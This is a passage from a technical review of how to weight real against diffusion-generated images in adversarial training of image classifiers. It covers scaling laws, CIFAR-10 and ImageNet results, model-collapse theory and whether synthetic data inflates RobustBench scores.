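The fit is fragile because it uses only three points. If the middle real-only error had been 53.3% instead of 54.3%, β would be 0.8 and the floor 36%. The best α would move only to about 0.34, but the predicted peak would drop to 59.7%. If that error had been 55.3%, the fitted floor would be below zero, which is impossible. Differences of one percentage point are not unusual in robust training, so the curves need more sizes or repeated runs.

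That removes most of the saving, since six runs already take more compute than the five in the grid. The law is more useful for comparing several generators or set sizes, because the real curve needs fitting only once. Jain and colleagues say a relatively small sample is enough for the surrogate curve.

Jain and colleagues tested the law only on ordinary losses, so using it for robust error is an extrapolation. With β = 1, the law matches the robust accuracies for DDPM images at α = 0, at the peak and at α = 1 only if the error floor is 35.5%, which would limit the network to 64.5% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues later reached 67.3% with the same architecture, using newer images and much longer training, so the floor evidently depends on the training recipe. The curves should therefore come from runs with the recipe planned for the final model.

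### Adjusting α during training

Xing and colleagues avoid separate runs by adjusting w, their weight for each generated example, while the network trains. In terms of α, the algorithm tries to minimise

$$\Phi(\alpha)=c\,b^2(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2\frac{v_r}{n}+(1-\alpha)^2\frac{v_g}{m}.$$

Here b is the difference between the average adversarial losses on generated and real images, v_r and v_g are the variances of the loss on real and generated images, and c is a coefficient the user chooses. The published formula has v_r in both places, apparently a misprint, since the algorithm also computes v_g. Φ has the same form as the error in the averaging problem, with measured losses in place of the unknown bias and noise.

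The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose an initial w and begin adversarial training with the weighted loss.
2. For every batch, compute the mean and variance of the adversarial loss separately for real and generated images. Add them to running totals in which older batches count less.
3. After a fixed number of batches, use the totals to estimate b, v_r and v_g, and change w in the direction that lowers Φ. Then reset the totals.
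4. Stop adjusting w after the first 20% of training, to limit overfitting, and keep it fixed from then on.

The theory calls for the bias and variance of gradients, but Xing and colleagues use losses because gradient statistics are volatile in large networks. They leave out the label error, arguing that a good labeller is usually available.

They tested the algorithm on their airplane and car task, with 1,000 labelled real images and an extra set that was half ideal and half poor data. The table gives average robust accuracy over ten runs, with standard errors in brackets.

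| Extra images | α without weighting | No weighting | Algorithm | Best fixed w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.83 | 78.5% (0.4) | 78.7% (0.9) | 78.7% (0.9) |
| 2,000 | 0.33 | 76.1% (1.7) | 79.4% (1.3) | 79.6% (1.3) |
| 4,000 | 0.20 | 81.7% (1.0) | 84.1% (0.7) | 84.3% (0.7) |
| 18,000 | 0.05 | 86.2% (0.6) | 87.7% (0.4) | 87.5% (0.3) |

The algorithm matched the best fixed weight from a grid search at every dataset size. Its gain over no weighting is negligible for 200 images and between 1.4 and 3.3 points for the larger sets. Those larger gains are each about two standard errors or less, but the algorithm did better than no weighting at every one of those sizes.

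The algorithm saves a lot of time because it takes one full training run plus a few epochs to choose c, while a grid search takes most of a full run for every weight.

The choice of c strongly affects the weight. With 50,000 real images, a million generated ones, loss variances of 1 and a difference in average loss of 0.05, Φ is lowest at α = 0.99 when c = 1, and getting α = 0.3 requires a c of about 0.003. The algorithm therefore replaces a search over α with a quicker search over c. The average loss is also an imperfect sign of bias, because two sets of images can be equally hard for the network and still pull its parameters in different directions.

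### Weights for single images

In the airplane and car experiment, the same weight w applied to both the useful extra images and the irrelevant ones. Separate weights could give the useful half more influence.

One principled choice is the importance weight, an image's probability under the real distribution divided by its probability under the generator. If the generator can produce every kind of real image, the weighted average loss on generated images equals the average loss on real ones, so the bias disappears. *Generative Data Augmentation via Diffusion Distillation, Adversarial Alignment, and Importance Reweighting* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes such reweighting in a pipeline meant to deal with the biased gradients that a classifier gets from synthetic images.

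Unequal weights increase variance. Suppose a tenth of the generated images have weight 9 and the rest have weight 1/9. The average weight is 1, but an average over a million such images is about as noisy as one over 123,000 equally weighted images. The probabilities are also hard to estimate for images, and weighting cannot add images that the generator never produces.

A simpler method scores each example with a trained model. For agricultural prediction, *Task-Conditioned Synthetic Data Generation for Improving Machine Learning Performance* (2026) gives every synthetic example a base weight of 0.3 and raises it for examples on which a teacher model scores well. The method adds up losses instead of averaging each source, so the mixing weight α depends on the number of real and synthetic examples as well as the base weight. Without the teacher's adjustment, equal numbers of real and synthetic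 examples give α = 0.77, and twenty synthetic examples for each real one give α = 0.14.

It isn't clear which images should get more weight in robust training. Weighting by a teacher's confidence favours easy images, but Ghosh and colleagues got better results by selecting images near the decision boundary, though only when they mixed in random ones. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves for a simplified model that adding hard examples to adversarial training lowers robust accuracy, even on hard test examples, although clean accuracy on those examples rises. Giving the hardest images the most weight could therefore reduce robustness.

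Reweighting individual examples is an older idea in adversarial training. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) cites methods based on geometry, on probabilistic margins and on memorisation. Any such scheme can be combined with a mixing weight by rescaling the generated images' weights to average 1. This keeps the total weight of the generated term at 1 − α, so that comparisons between weighting schemes don't also change the effective α.

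## Very large generated sets and the place of real data

The sweeps that put the best α for CIFAR-10 at about 0.3 used a million generated images, but the most robust networks since then have trained on 50 to 300 million. With so many generated images, the 50,000 real ones may no longer need a separate weight.

### More images need longer training

Gowal and colleagues raised the number of DDPM images from 1 million to 100 million. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60.7% to 63.4% for the WRN-28-10 and from 63.6% to 66.1% for the WRN-70-16. But they also trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 400, so the gain isn't due to the extra images alone. At 50,000 draws per epoch, 2,000 epochs make 100 million draws, which is just enough to use each generated image once if no real images are drawn.

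Wang and colleagues fixed training at 400 epochs and varied only the number of EDM images. The middle column estimates how many different images the network saw, assuming random draws with α = 0.3 for the first row and 0.2 for the others.

| Generated images stored | Different generated images drawn | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 63.4% |
| 5 million | 4.8 million | 64.1% |
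| 10 million | 8.0 million | 64.2% |
| 20 million | 11.0 million | 64.3% |
| 50 million | 13.7 million | 64.5% |

Increasing the generated set from 1 million to 50 million images added only 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues think the network is too small to use all the images. That may be part of the reason, but a simpler one is that a 400-epoch run never draws most of them.

Longer runs gained much more. With 50 million images and 1,600 epochs, the same small network reached 67.2%, about the same as in the 2,400-epoch run with 20 million images. The WRN-70-16 rose from 65.5% with 1 million images and 400 epochs to 70.7% with 50 million images and 2,000 epochs. On CIFAR-100, the same two changes raised it from 38.7% to 42.7%. A very large generated set is therefore useful mainly because it lets training continue longer without repeating images too often.

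### A scaling law with generator quality in it

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) carried out 238 training runs on CIFAR-10 to measure how robustness scales with network size (6 million to 316 million parameters), the number of generated training images (5 million to 100 million) and generator quality (FIDs from 35.5 to 1.65). The runs behind the scaling law included no real images (α = 0), and with rare exceptions each run used each generated image once.

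They fitted several formulas to the results. In the one that is easiest to interpret, the test loss is

$$L\ \approx\ \frac{6.69}{P^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{m^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16},$$

where P is the number of parameters, m the number of generated images and F the generator's FID. The loss is TRADES with β = 5. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither changes the third. A worse generator raises this floor. It also makes the second term smaller, because there is less to gain from more of its images.

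Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that predicts robust accuracy from the loss L, roughly 1.258 − 0.750L. This is accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about a percentage point higher than under AutoAttack. Putting the published constants into both formulas gives the following predictions for a network with 316 million parameters.

| Generated images | Best generator tested (FID 1.65) | Perfect generator (FID 0) |
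|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 65% | 67% |
| 100 million | 71% | 74% |
| 1 billion | 74% | 79% |
| unlimited | 79% | 85% |
| unlimited, with a network of unlimited size | 84% | 90% |

The gap between the two columns grows from two points to about six. A slightly flawed generator does little harm when images are scarce, but once they are plentiful, its errors make up a large part of the remaining error, much as the bias does in the averaging problem.

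The formula fitted badly when Bartoldson and colleagues included the worst generator, so they added a more complicated version in which poor images cause overfitting sooner. An FID of zero doesn't guarantee an unlimited supply of new images, because FID can't detect copying. The formula also can't give the best weight for real data, since α is zero throughout.

Under the scaling law, the network and the number of images should grow at about the same rate when the generator is good. By that standard, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about a point better. With the worst generator, the curves indicated that most extra computation should go into a larger network rather than more images.

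### A record without real images, and one with them

In one run, Bartoldson and colleagues tested α = 0 at full scale. They trained a network on 300 million generated images, 100 million from each of their three best generators, using each image once and no CIFAR-10 photographs. It reached 71.7% robust and 93.3% clean accuracy, compared with 70.7% and 93.3% for the best model of Wang and colleagues, which used real images for a fifth of its draws.

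Their most robust network did use real data, with one real image for every seven generated ones (α = 0.125). It had 366 million parameters, trained for 500 million draws and reached 73.7%. Each real image appeared about 1,250 times and each generated image about 1.5 times, so a real image counted roughly 860 times as much as a generated one. Pooling the real and generated images would have given α = 0.00017.

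The second run was also much longer, so the two-point difference between these runs can't be attributed to real images alone. The scaling law, which was fitted without real images, offers an indirect check. For 366 million parameters and 500 million images at an FID of 1.65, it predicts about 74% accuracy under PGD. The run with real images reached 73.7% under AutoAttack, which would be about 75% under PGD. Rounding in the published constants could explain the gap of about one point, so there is little sign that the real images contributed much.

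### Where robustness levels off

The law's limit of about 90% is extrapolated from networks that reached 74% at most. The more complicated version of the law gives a limit nearer 87%. Getting close to either limit would take an enormous amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024. Their best run took a little over 10²¹ operations.

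To see why the curve might stop short of 100%, they looked at the 2,629 test images (out of 10,000) on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team classified the altered images and later the originals, and were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered ones. Assuming people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.5%, close to the scaling law's limit.

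They judged that 727 of the altered images no longer showed the labelled object clearly. Some had become ambiguous, and both people and the network put others in a different class. Without these images, the network's score rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

The match at 90% is suggestive, but three people from the research group are a very small sample. The attack also targeted the network rather than the people, so 90.5% does not measure human accuracy under attack. The study does make it plausible that part of the remaining error comes from images whose labels are no longer correct, and no choice of α can remove that part.

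Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found even smaller returns from scaling in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training. They then fitted a power law to the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of computation and got an exponent of 0.01. At that rate, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, for example raising it from 60% to 61.4%.

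By comparison, the law of Bartoldson and colleagues gives about three points for ten times the computation, starting from 316 million parameters and 100 million images. Much of the difference may come from the data. Debenedetti and colleagues used either no generated images or a fixed set of 1 million, so the supply of new images did not grow with their networks and training runs. They also found that whether a run used generated data was among the best predictors of its robustness. With generated data, the choice of loss mattered less and network size mattered more.

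*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports similarly slow growth across 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Robustness rose roughly with the logarithm of both data and model size. The tests used random noise, masks and style changes instead of gradient-based attacks, so the results are only loosely comparable.

### A sweep of α with 50 million images

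The most direct evidence about real data comes from vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and learn which patches to combine. WideResNets instead slide small filters across the image. Transformers usually need more data, and for years WideResNets were more robust on small datasets.

Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), trained transformers on the 50 million EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released. They varied the share of generated images from 0 to 1 for a transformer with 85 million parameters, training for 1,000 epochs at each setting. Converted to α, the results under a 40-step PGD attack were:

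| α | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.9% | 77.2% |
| 0.9 | 62.6% | 88.9% |
| 0.8 | 66.7% | 91.3% |
| 0.6 | 70.0% | 93.0% |
| 0.5 | 71.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.4 | 72.3% | 93.6% |
| 0.3 | 72.7% | 93.9% |
| 0.2 | 73.5% | 94.2% |
| 0.1 | 73.8% | 94.4% |
| 0 | 73.6% | 94.4% |

Accuracy is highest at α = 0.1, but leaving out the real images altogether (α = 0) lowers it by only 0.21 points. That is less than the sampling error of a comparison on 10,000 test images, so the two settings are tied. The real images can't replace the generated ones, since accuracy falls at every step from α = 0.1 up to α = 1.

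The table exaggerates the damage from a high α because Wu, Song and colleagues tested the last checkpoint of each run, without early stopping. At α = 1, the network trained on each real image 1,000 times, so some of the 17-point loss is presumably robust overfitting. This doesn't affect the comparison between α = 0 and α = 0.1.

The paper attributes the low best α to the transformer's need for data, and contrasts it with the 0.2 that Wang and colleagues used for WideResNets. The size of the generated set explains the difference equally well, since the full WideResNet sweep used only a million images. Nobody in these studies ran the same sweep on a WideResNet with 50 million images, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

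Wu, Song and colleagues kept α at 0.2 for their main results. The 85-million-parameter transformer reached 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs and 72.5% after 6,000. A transformer with 302 million parameters reached 75.0% after 10,000 epochs, with 95.8% clean accuracy. SGD, the usual optimizer, worked badly for transformers, so they used a different one. Switching a WideResNet to the new optimizer changed its robust accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the improvement seems to come from the transformer and the longer training.

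The 73.7% network of Bartoldson and colleagues took first place for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench in July 2024, according to Wu, Song and colleagues, whose larger transformer then scored 1.3 points higher. The table compares these models with the earlier record.

| Model | Generated images | α | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 0.2 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
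| WideResNet, Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 0 | 93.3% | 71.7% |
| WideResNet, Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 0.125 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Transformer, Wu, Song and colleagues | 50 million | 0.2 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

All of these models have a low α, but α doesn't explain their order. The best model was trained on a sixth as many different generated images as the two above it in the table, and its images were slightly worse by FID. Training used each of them about eight times over 10,000 epochs. At this scale, reusing generated images several times can evidently still give a very good result.

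### ImageNet

In early ImageNet experiments, generated data added only 0.9 points to a ResNet-152 after 200 epochs. Newer experiments show larger gains. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* took networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs and trained them adversarially on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, with and without 4 million images from a recent diffusion model.

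The paper also tested using a diffusion model's internal features to train the classifier. These features are numbers that the model's inner layers compute when it removes noise from an image, and they describe the image's content. During adversarial training, the classifier receives the attacked image, while the frozen diffusion model receives a slightly noisy version of the original. An extra loss term trains the classifier to produce features that a small added network can match to those of the diffusion model. The diffusion model is not needed after training.

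| Training on ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B, robust accuracy | ViT-B/16, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| Real images and diffusion features | 51.8% | 53.0% |
| Real and generated images | 54.3% | 54.9% |
| Real and generated images and diffusion features | 56.4% | 55.5% |

Generated images added 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and 3.3 points for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. These gains are several times the early gain. The better generator is a likely reason, but the networks and their starting points also changed, and the comparison did not test a range of α values.

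The features gave a further gain when combined with generated images, but they helped less than the images did. On CIFAR-10 they added 2.4 points without generated data, 0.7 with a million generated images and about 0.6 with 20 million, so the benefits of the two seem to overlap. The features depend on more than training on noisy inputs. When the target was instead a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62.6%, lower than without such a target.

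Wu, Huang and colleagues reached 71.5% on ImageNet after dealing with the oscillating losses. They increased both the amount of generated data and the size of the network, and name both as important causes, so the result can't be credited to generated images alone.

### What α = 0 leaves out

A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on tens of millions of images from a good diffusion model performs almost as well without real training images. This applies only to the last stage of training, because the EDM generator that produced the 50 million images was itself trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Aligning the classifier's features with those of the same diffusion model gives the real images a second indirect influence on the classifier, and α measures neither influence.

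The result also doesn't carry over to weaker generators such as BigGAN, because more images don't remove a generator's bias. In the averaging problem, the best α for an unlimited generated set is B/(B + d/n), so a best value near 0.1 would mean that the generator's bias causes about a ninth as much error as the noise in the real set. The averaging problem is a loose analogy for a deep network, but this estimate fits the flat bottom of the transformer sweep.

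If the real images are available, an α of 0.1 to 0.2 is a sensible choice for a very large set from a good generator. In the transformer sweep, both values came within 0.3 points of the best result, and some real data gives protection if the generator is worse than its FID suggests. Setting α to zero makes more sense when the people training the classifier have the generated images but not the originals. They would still need some real images for validation.

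These experiments don't show how small the original real set could be. The CIFAR-10 studies varied the number of generated images, the network and the weight, but always used generators trained on the full dataset. A generator trained on 5,000 real photographs instead of 50,000 could still produce 50 million images, but it would have had far less to learn from.

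## When generated data hurts and what a weight cannot repair

In the averaging problem, a mixture at the best α always beats real data alone, however bad the generator is. Jain and colleagues conclude that substitute data generally helps if it gets the right weight. By contrast, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) find in *Strong Model Collapse* that generated data with a fixed bias eventually stops a model from improving, even with weighting, and that the best course is to discard the generated data as the real data grows. Both results can hold because they describe different limits.

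### Strong model collapse

Model collapse usually means the decline of a generative model that trains again and again on its own output. Dohmatob and colleagues studied a single round of training on a mixture. In their linear regression problem, the real labels follow a rule w₁ plus noise of variance σ². The generated examples have the same kind of inputs, but their labels follow a slightly wrong rule w₂. The average squared difference between the two rules' answers is c². If the two sets are pooled and the total number of examples N is much larger than the dimension d, the error is about

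$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{N}+(1-\alpha)^2c^2.$$

More data shrinks the first term, but the second stays the same as long as the generated share, 1 − α, is fixed. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse.

They stress that even 1% of synthetic data can cause it. That is true in the limit, but at 1% the floor is very low. With σ² and c² both equal to 1, the floor is 0.0001, and the sampling error only falls to that level at 10,000 examples per dimension. At α = 0.3 the floor is 0.49, which would exceed the sampling error almost from the start.

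Their experiments also covered models beyond linear ones. In two-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, gains from more data slowed and then stopped as the synthetic share rose. They also trained GPT-2, a small language model, on a mix of children's stories and stories generated by another GPT-2. Moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed the gains from more data. They expect those gains to stop eventually, but the runs weren't long enough to show this.

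### What happens as the real data grows

When real and generated data have separate weights, the linear problem has the same error formula as the averaging problem, except that c² replaces the generator bias B. The table uses d = 100, B = 0.1 and unlimited generated data.

| Real examples (n) | Error, real only | Best α | Error at best α | Reduction | Error at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1000 | 0.50 | 0.0500 | 50% | 0.0500 |
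| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.91 | 0.0091 | 9% | 0.0275 |
| 100,000 | 0.00100 | 0.990 | 0.00099 | 1% | 0.0253 |
| 1 million | 0.00010 | 0.999 | 0.0000999 | 0.1% | 0.0250 |

The best mixture beats real data alone in every row, as Jain and colleagues proved, but its advantage shrinks towards zero. With α fixed at 0.5, the error never falls below 0.025, as Dohmatob and colleagues found. At 100,000 real examples, the error is 25 times that of real data alone.

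Dohmatob and colleagues ran a simulation with 10,000 real examples in 100 dimensions, and the best weight on the generated data was close to zero. The averaging formula agrees. For a bias of 1 it puts α at 0.99 or higher, and discarding the generated data would then raise the error by at most about 1%. (Their printed formula for the best weight tends to the opposite limit, apparently because of a misprint, since their text and simulation both favour real data.)

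The question hardly arises for CIFAR-10, because the real set stays at 50,000 images, but it matters to a team that keeps collecting photographs. Such a team should test an α of 0.3 again before carrying it over from a small dataset to a large one. Generated data can still help with a large real set, as it did on ImageNet in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. But ImageNet is a much harder problem than CIFAR-10, so 1.3 million images may still be few for it.

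### When the generator learns from the same data

A generator trained on the real set usually improves with more real images, so a fixed B is an odd assumption. Two small variations on the averaging problem illustrate what could change, though neither models an actual image generator.

Suppose first that the generator has learned its mean from 2n real examples, separate from the n examples in the training set. Its bias is then d/(2n) on average, which shrinks as n grows. The best α is now 1/3 at every n instead of tending to 1. The error is always a third of the error with real data alone, as one would expect from three times as much real data.

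Now suppose the generator has seen only the n training examples, and its mean is the sample mean shrunk part of the way towards zero. Mixing real and generated data then gives the sample mean with less shrinkage than the generator applies. If the true mean has a squared length of 0.4, with d = 100 and n = 1,000, the best total shrinkage is 20%. A generator that shrinks by 40% gives this total at α = 0.5, which reduces the error from 0.100 to 0.080.

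With 10,000 real examples, the best shrinkage is only 2.4%. If the generator still shrinks by 40%, the best α is 0.94, and if its shrinkage has fallen to 4.9%, the best α is still 0.5. In both cases the error falls only from 0.0100 to 0.0098. The best α can therefore stay the same while the benefit of the generated data almost disappears, so a low best α doesn't by itself show that the generated data helps much.

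*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) makes the general point that samples from a generator carry no information about the world beyond its training data. They can help only because the generator acts as a regularised estimator, which lowers variance but adds some bias. Drawing more samples doesn't remove that bias or the uncertainty that comes from the generator's finite training set.

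For ordinary classifiers, *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) tested how much this regularisation helps when the generators are trained without outside images. Synthetic data helped most when classifiers could detect little difference between generated and real images and a classifier trained only on real images had room to improve. When classifiers could detect a large difference, synthetic data helped little or did harm. Traditional augmentation achieved most of the largest gains in the same number of training steps. In robust training, however, Rice and colleagues found that traditional augmentation did no better than early stopping.

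### The error floor under gradient descent

The formulas so far describe the exact minimum of a loss. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* examines whether SGD, which only approaches that minimum, has the same floor. The setting is again a linear model with a true rule w₁ and a wrong rule w₂, and SGD uses each example once, in random order.

Each real example pulls the parameters towards w₁ and each generated one towards w₂. The average pull is towards αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂, which misses the true rule by (1 − α)(w₂ − w₁). As the number of examples grows at a fixed α, the excess error settles at a level proportional to

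$$(1-\alpha)^2\,\|w_2-w_1\|^2,$$

where the distance takes the covariance of the inputs into account. Switching at random between the two sources also adds noise, but that noise dies out with more data. The paper proves a lower bound of the same order, so the floor is not a weakness of the analysis. Averaging the parameters over all steps, a common way to reduce noise, doesn't remove it either.

Changing the order of the data can remove error that weighting cannot. If SGD goes through all the generated examples first and then all the real ones, the error tends to zero as both sets grow, even if most of the data is generated. The wrong rule in the generated data then affects only where the real stage starts. In a direction where the inputs have variance λ, N real steps of size η shrink the initial error by a factor of about (1 − ηλ)^N. With ηλ = 0.01, 500 steps leave less than 1% of it, but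 with ηλ = 0.0001 they leave 95%. Generated data is therefore most useful where it corrects errors that real data would correct slowly. The paper proves that this two-stage training beats real data alone exactly when the generated stage gives a starting point that leaves less error after the same real steps.

This schedule sets the mixing weight α to 0 and later to 1. The CIFAR-10 sweeps held α constant within each run, so they don't test it. The theorem also assumes a new real example at every step. A real-only stage on CIFAR-10 would soon repeat the dataset's 50,000 images, which risks robust overfitting. Anyone who tries the schedule should keep the last stage short and monitor robust accuracy on held-out real images.

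Robust image classifiers seem to have a floor of this kind, since the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues has a term that doesn't shrink with more images. But judging by the transformer sweep, the floor has not yet made real images important on CIFAR-10.

Both theories also predict that generated data can harm larger models more than smaller ones. Dohmatob and colleagues saw this in their digit networks. When they trained GPT-2 models on synthetic stories alone, the deeper models did better than the shallower ones with fewer than 10 billion tokens (pieces of text) and worse with more than 30 billion. Their theory also predicts that the harm may lessen once models are large enough to fit every training example.

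This is compatible with the argument by Gowal and colleagues that larger networks tolerate unrealistic images better, because the two arguments concern different errors. A large network can fit an unrealistic image without changing its predictions on realistic ones. In these regression problems, the inputs are realistic but the labels are wrong, and a larger model fits the wrong labels more closely.

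### Repeated regeneration and the golden ratio

In a different line of theory, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) derives a best real weight of 0.618 for models trained in many rounds. Each round, the trainer collects n new real examples, draws m examples from the previous round's model and trains the next model on both, with weight α on the real ones. Real data from earlier rounds is no longer available, for instance because privacy law limits how long a company may store it.

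For estimating an average with noise of variance 1 in one dimension, the long-run error V satisfies

$$V=\frac{\alpha^2}{n}+(1-\alpha)^2\Big(V+\frac1m\Big).$$

The first term is the noise in the new real data. The second contains the previous model's error and the noise from sampling that model. Solving for V and minimising over α gives

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\sqrt{k^2+4k}-k}{2},\qquad k=\frac nm.$$

For equal amounts of real and generated data, k is 1 and α* is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The long-run error is then 38% lower than with the newest real batch alone. Pooling sets α to 0.5, which gives a slightly higher error. He and colleagues derive the same weight for a broad class of regression models when the samples are large.

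*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2026) extends the result to linear models with more parameters than examples. The best weight is again 0.618 if the model fits the training labels exactly. With a ridge penalty, it lies between 0.5 and 1, and it approaches 1 when the penalty is very strong.

The generated data helps in these settings because it carries information from real batches that no longer exist. A batch from j rounds ago still influences the current model with weight α(1 − α)^j. One-off augmentation has no earlier batches, and every generated image derives from the same real set. Garg et al. also analysed this case, by reusing one batch of real labels in every round. Reusing the batch multiplies the part of the error due to noise by 1/(α(2 − α)). That factor is 1 at α = 1, 1.17 at α = 0.618 and 1.96 at α = 0.3, so the best choice is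 to use no generated labels. He et al. compare such data to bootstrapping, which draws repeated samples from one dataset and can't add information to it.

Neither 0.618 nor 1 is a good guide to weighting data in robust training. Both come from analyses that use ordinary losses and models that can represent the true rule, where new inputs add little beyond their labels. In robust training, new inputs help the classifier even when their labels add no information.

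For 50,000 real and 1 million generated images, the formula gives 0.20, close to the weights that work on CIFAR-10. This looks like a coincidence, because the formula gives 0.62 for 50,000 generated images, where Wang and colleagues used 0.3, and 0.03 for 50 million, where they used 0.2.

### Faults in practice and how to recognise them

A low score after adding generated data can have several causes, and only some of them respond to a change in α.

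| Fault | How it shows | Does changing α help? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing kinds of image | low coverage of real images; some classes or subgroups get worse when generated data is added | partly; a higher α brings back only what the real set contains | another generator, or extra images of the missing kinds |
| Unrealistic images | a classifier easily tells them from real ones | partly; a higher α also reduces the weight of the good images | filter the set or replace it |
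| Wrong labels | the labeller does badly on held-out real images, and the robust model repeats its confusions | partly; a higher α dilutes them | label the images again |
| Too small a network | low robust accuracy even on the training images | a little | a larger network; the data can stay |
| Validation on generated images | the validation score is far above the score on real images | no; the fault leads to a wrong choice of α | held-out real images |

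The kinds of image a generator misses are easy to overlook because each picture it makes can look perfect. Suppose 5% of real photographs show something the generator never produces. A batch of 1,024 contains 51 of them on average at α = 1 but only 15 at α = 0.3. Raising α to 0.6 doubles that number to 31, but it also makes training repeat all the other real images twice as often. Keeping α at 0.3 and drawing only those 5% more often avoids this, but it adds no new variety, which has to come from a better generator or more photographs.

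Filtering can remove unrealistic images, while α can't reduce their influence separately because it applies equally to all generated images. Sehwag and colleagues scored 6 million DDPM images by how easily a classifier could recognise them as synthetic and sorted them into ten equal groups. They trained a small network on each group together with the CIFAR-10 training images. The group that looked most real gave the highest robust accuracy, up to four points above the group that looked least real. Better generators produce fewer unrealistic images to filter out.

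Wrong labels are often the easiest fault to repair, since the images can stay. If a labeller is right on 80% of generated images, 14% of the images in a batch have wrong labels at α = 0.3. Raising α to 0.6 reduces that to 8%. Keeping α at 0.3 and using a labeller that is right on 90% reduces it to 7%, without giving up any generated images. Random mistakes largely average out over a million images. Consistent mistakes, such as labelling every cat in a certain pose a dog, are worse because they act like the wrong rule w₂ and leave an error that more images don't remove. A table of the labeller's errors by class on held-out real images is therefore more useful than its overall accuracy.

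A network that is too small has low robust accuracy on the training images and about the same accuracy on test images. It isn't overfitting, so more data can help only a little. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* states that, in ordinary training, generated data can reduce the expected loss by at most the gap between the classifier trained only on real data and the best classifier the same network could represent. Raising α may help slightly because the network then uses less of its capacity on generated images, but a larger network addresses the cause.

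Validating on generated images biases the choice of α towards 0, because a classifier trained only on a generator's output usually scores highest on other images from that generator. This happens even when α = 0 does badly on real images, as it did with BigGAN.

Some training runs go badly even though nothing is wrong with the data. For example, Wu, Huang and colleagues saw oscillating losses on ImageNet that required changes to the training procedure.

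### Do generated images inflate benchmark scores?

The faults above lower robust accuracy on real test images. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, raise the opposite worry, that generated data makes the test scores too high. Much depends on the answer, because all the top models on RobustBench's adversarial leaderboard use generated data, as Siedel and colleagues point out. (The top models for random image corruptions rely on rule-based distortions instead.)

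Pan and colleagues argue that a generator producing tens of millions of images will, by chance, produce some that closely resemble the test images, so classifiers in effect train on near-duplicates of the test set. They call this an "Implicit Information Advantage". They report that the synthetic sets are much more similar to the test images than the original training set is, as measured by image features. The test images with the closest synthetic matches gain the most from synthetic data. Training on about 1% of the synthetic images, chosen for their similarity to the test images, can give robustness comparable to training on the full set.

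The greater similarity is expected of any very large set. If images vary in about 20 independent directions, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the twentieth root of the number of images. A set 1,000 times as large would then contain matches about 29% closer, even if it consisted of new photographs. When Gowal and colleagues compared DDPM images with equal numbers of training and test images, the generated images were no closer to the test set than to the training set.

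If the generator and everything else in training used only the training images, the generated set contains no information about which photographs are in the test set. It will resemble other new photographs from the same source as closely as it resembles the test photographs, so the test score is a fair estimate of robust accuracy on such photographs, however closely the generated images match the test set.

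The link between similarity and gains doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either, because useful training data should help most on the test images it most resembles, whether or not the score is inflated.

The 1% result is harder to dismiss, but it has a weakness. If the subset was chosen for its similarity to the test images, as the argument requires, then the selection used the test set. That could explain why the subset does well, while the full set does well because it covers the whole distribution. The images may also be useful simply because they are realistic. The experiment by Sehwag and colleagues supports this explanation, since their score measured how real an image looked rather than its similarity to particular test images.

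Generated data may appear to help more than it does if information about the test set has influenced the generator or the training recipe. A generator trained on outside photographs may have seen the test images or near-copies of them. The original training set may also contain near-copies of test images, which a generator can then reproduce in many versions. Researchers have also used the CIFAR-10 test set for years to decide which generators and training recipes to pursue, so some of the gains may be specific to that test set.

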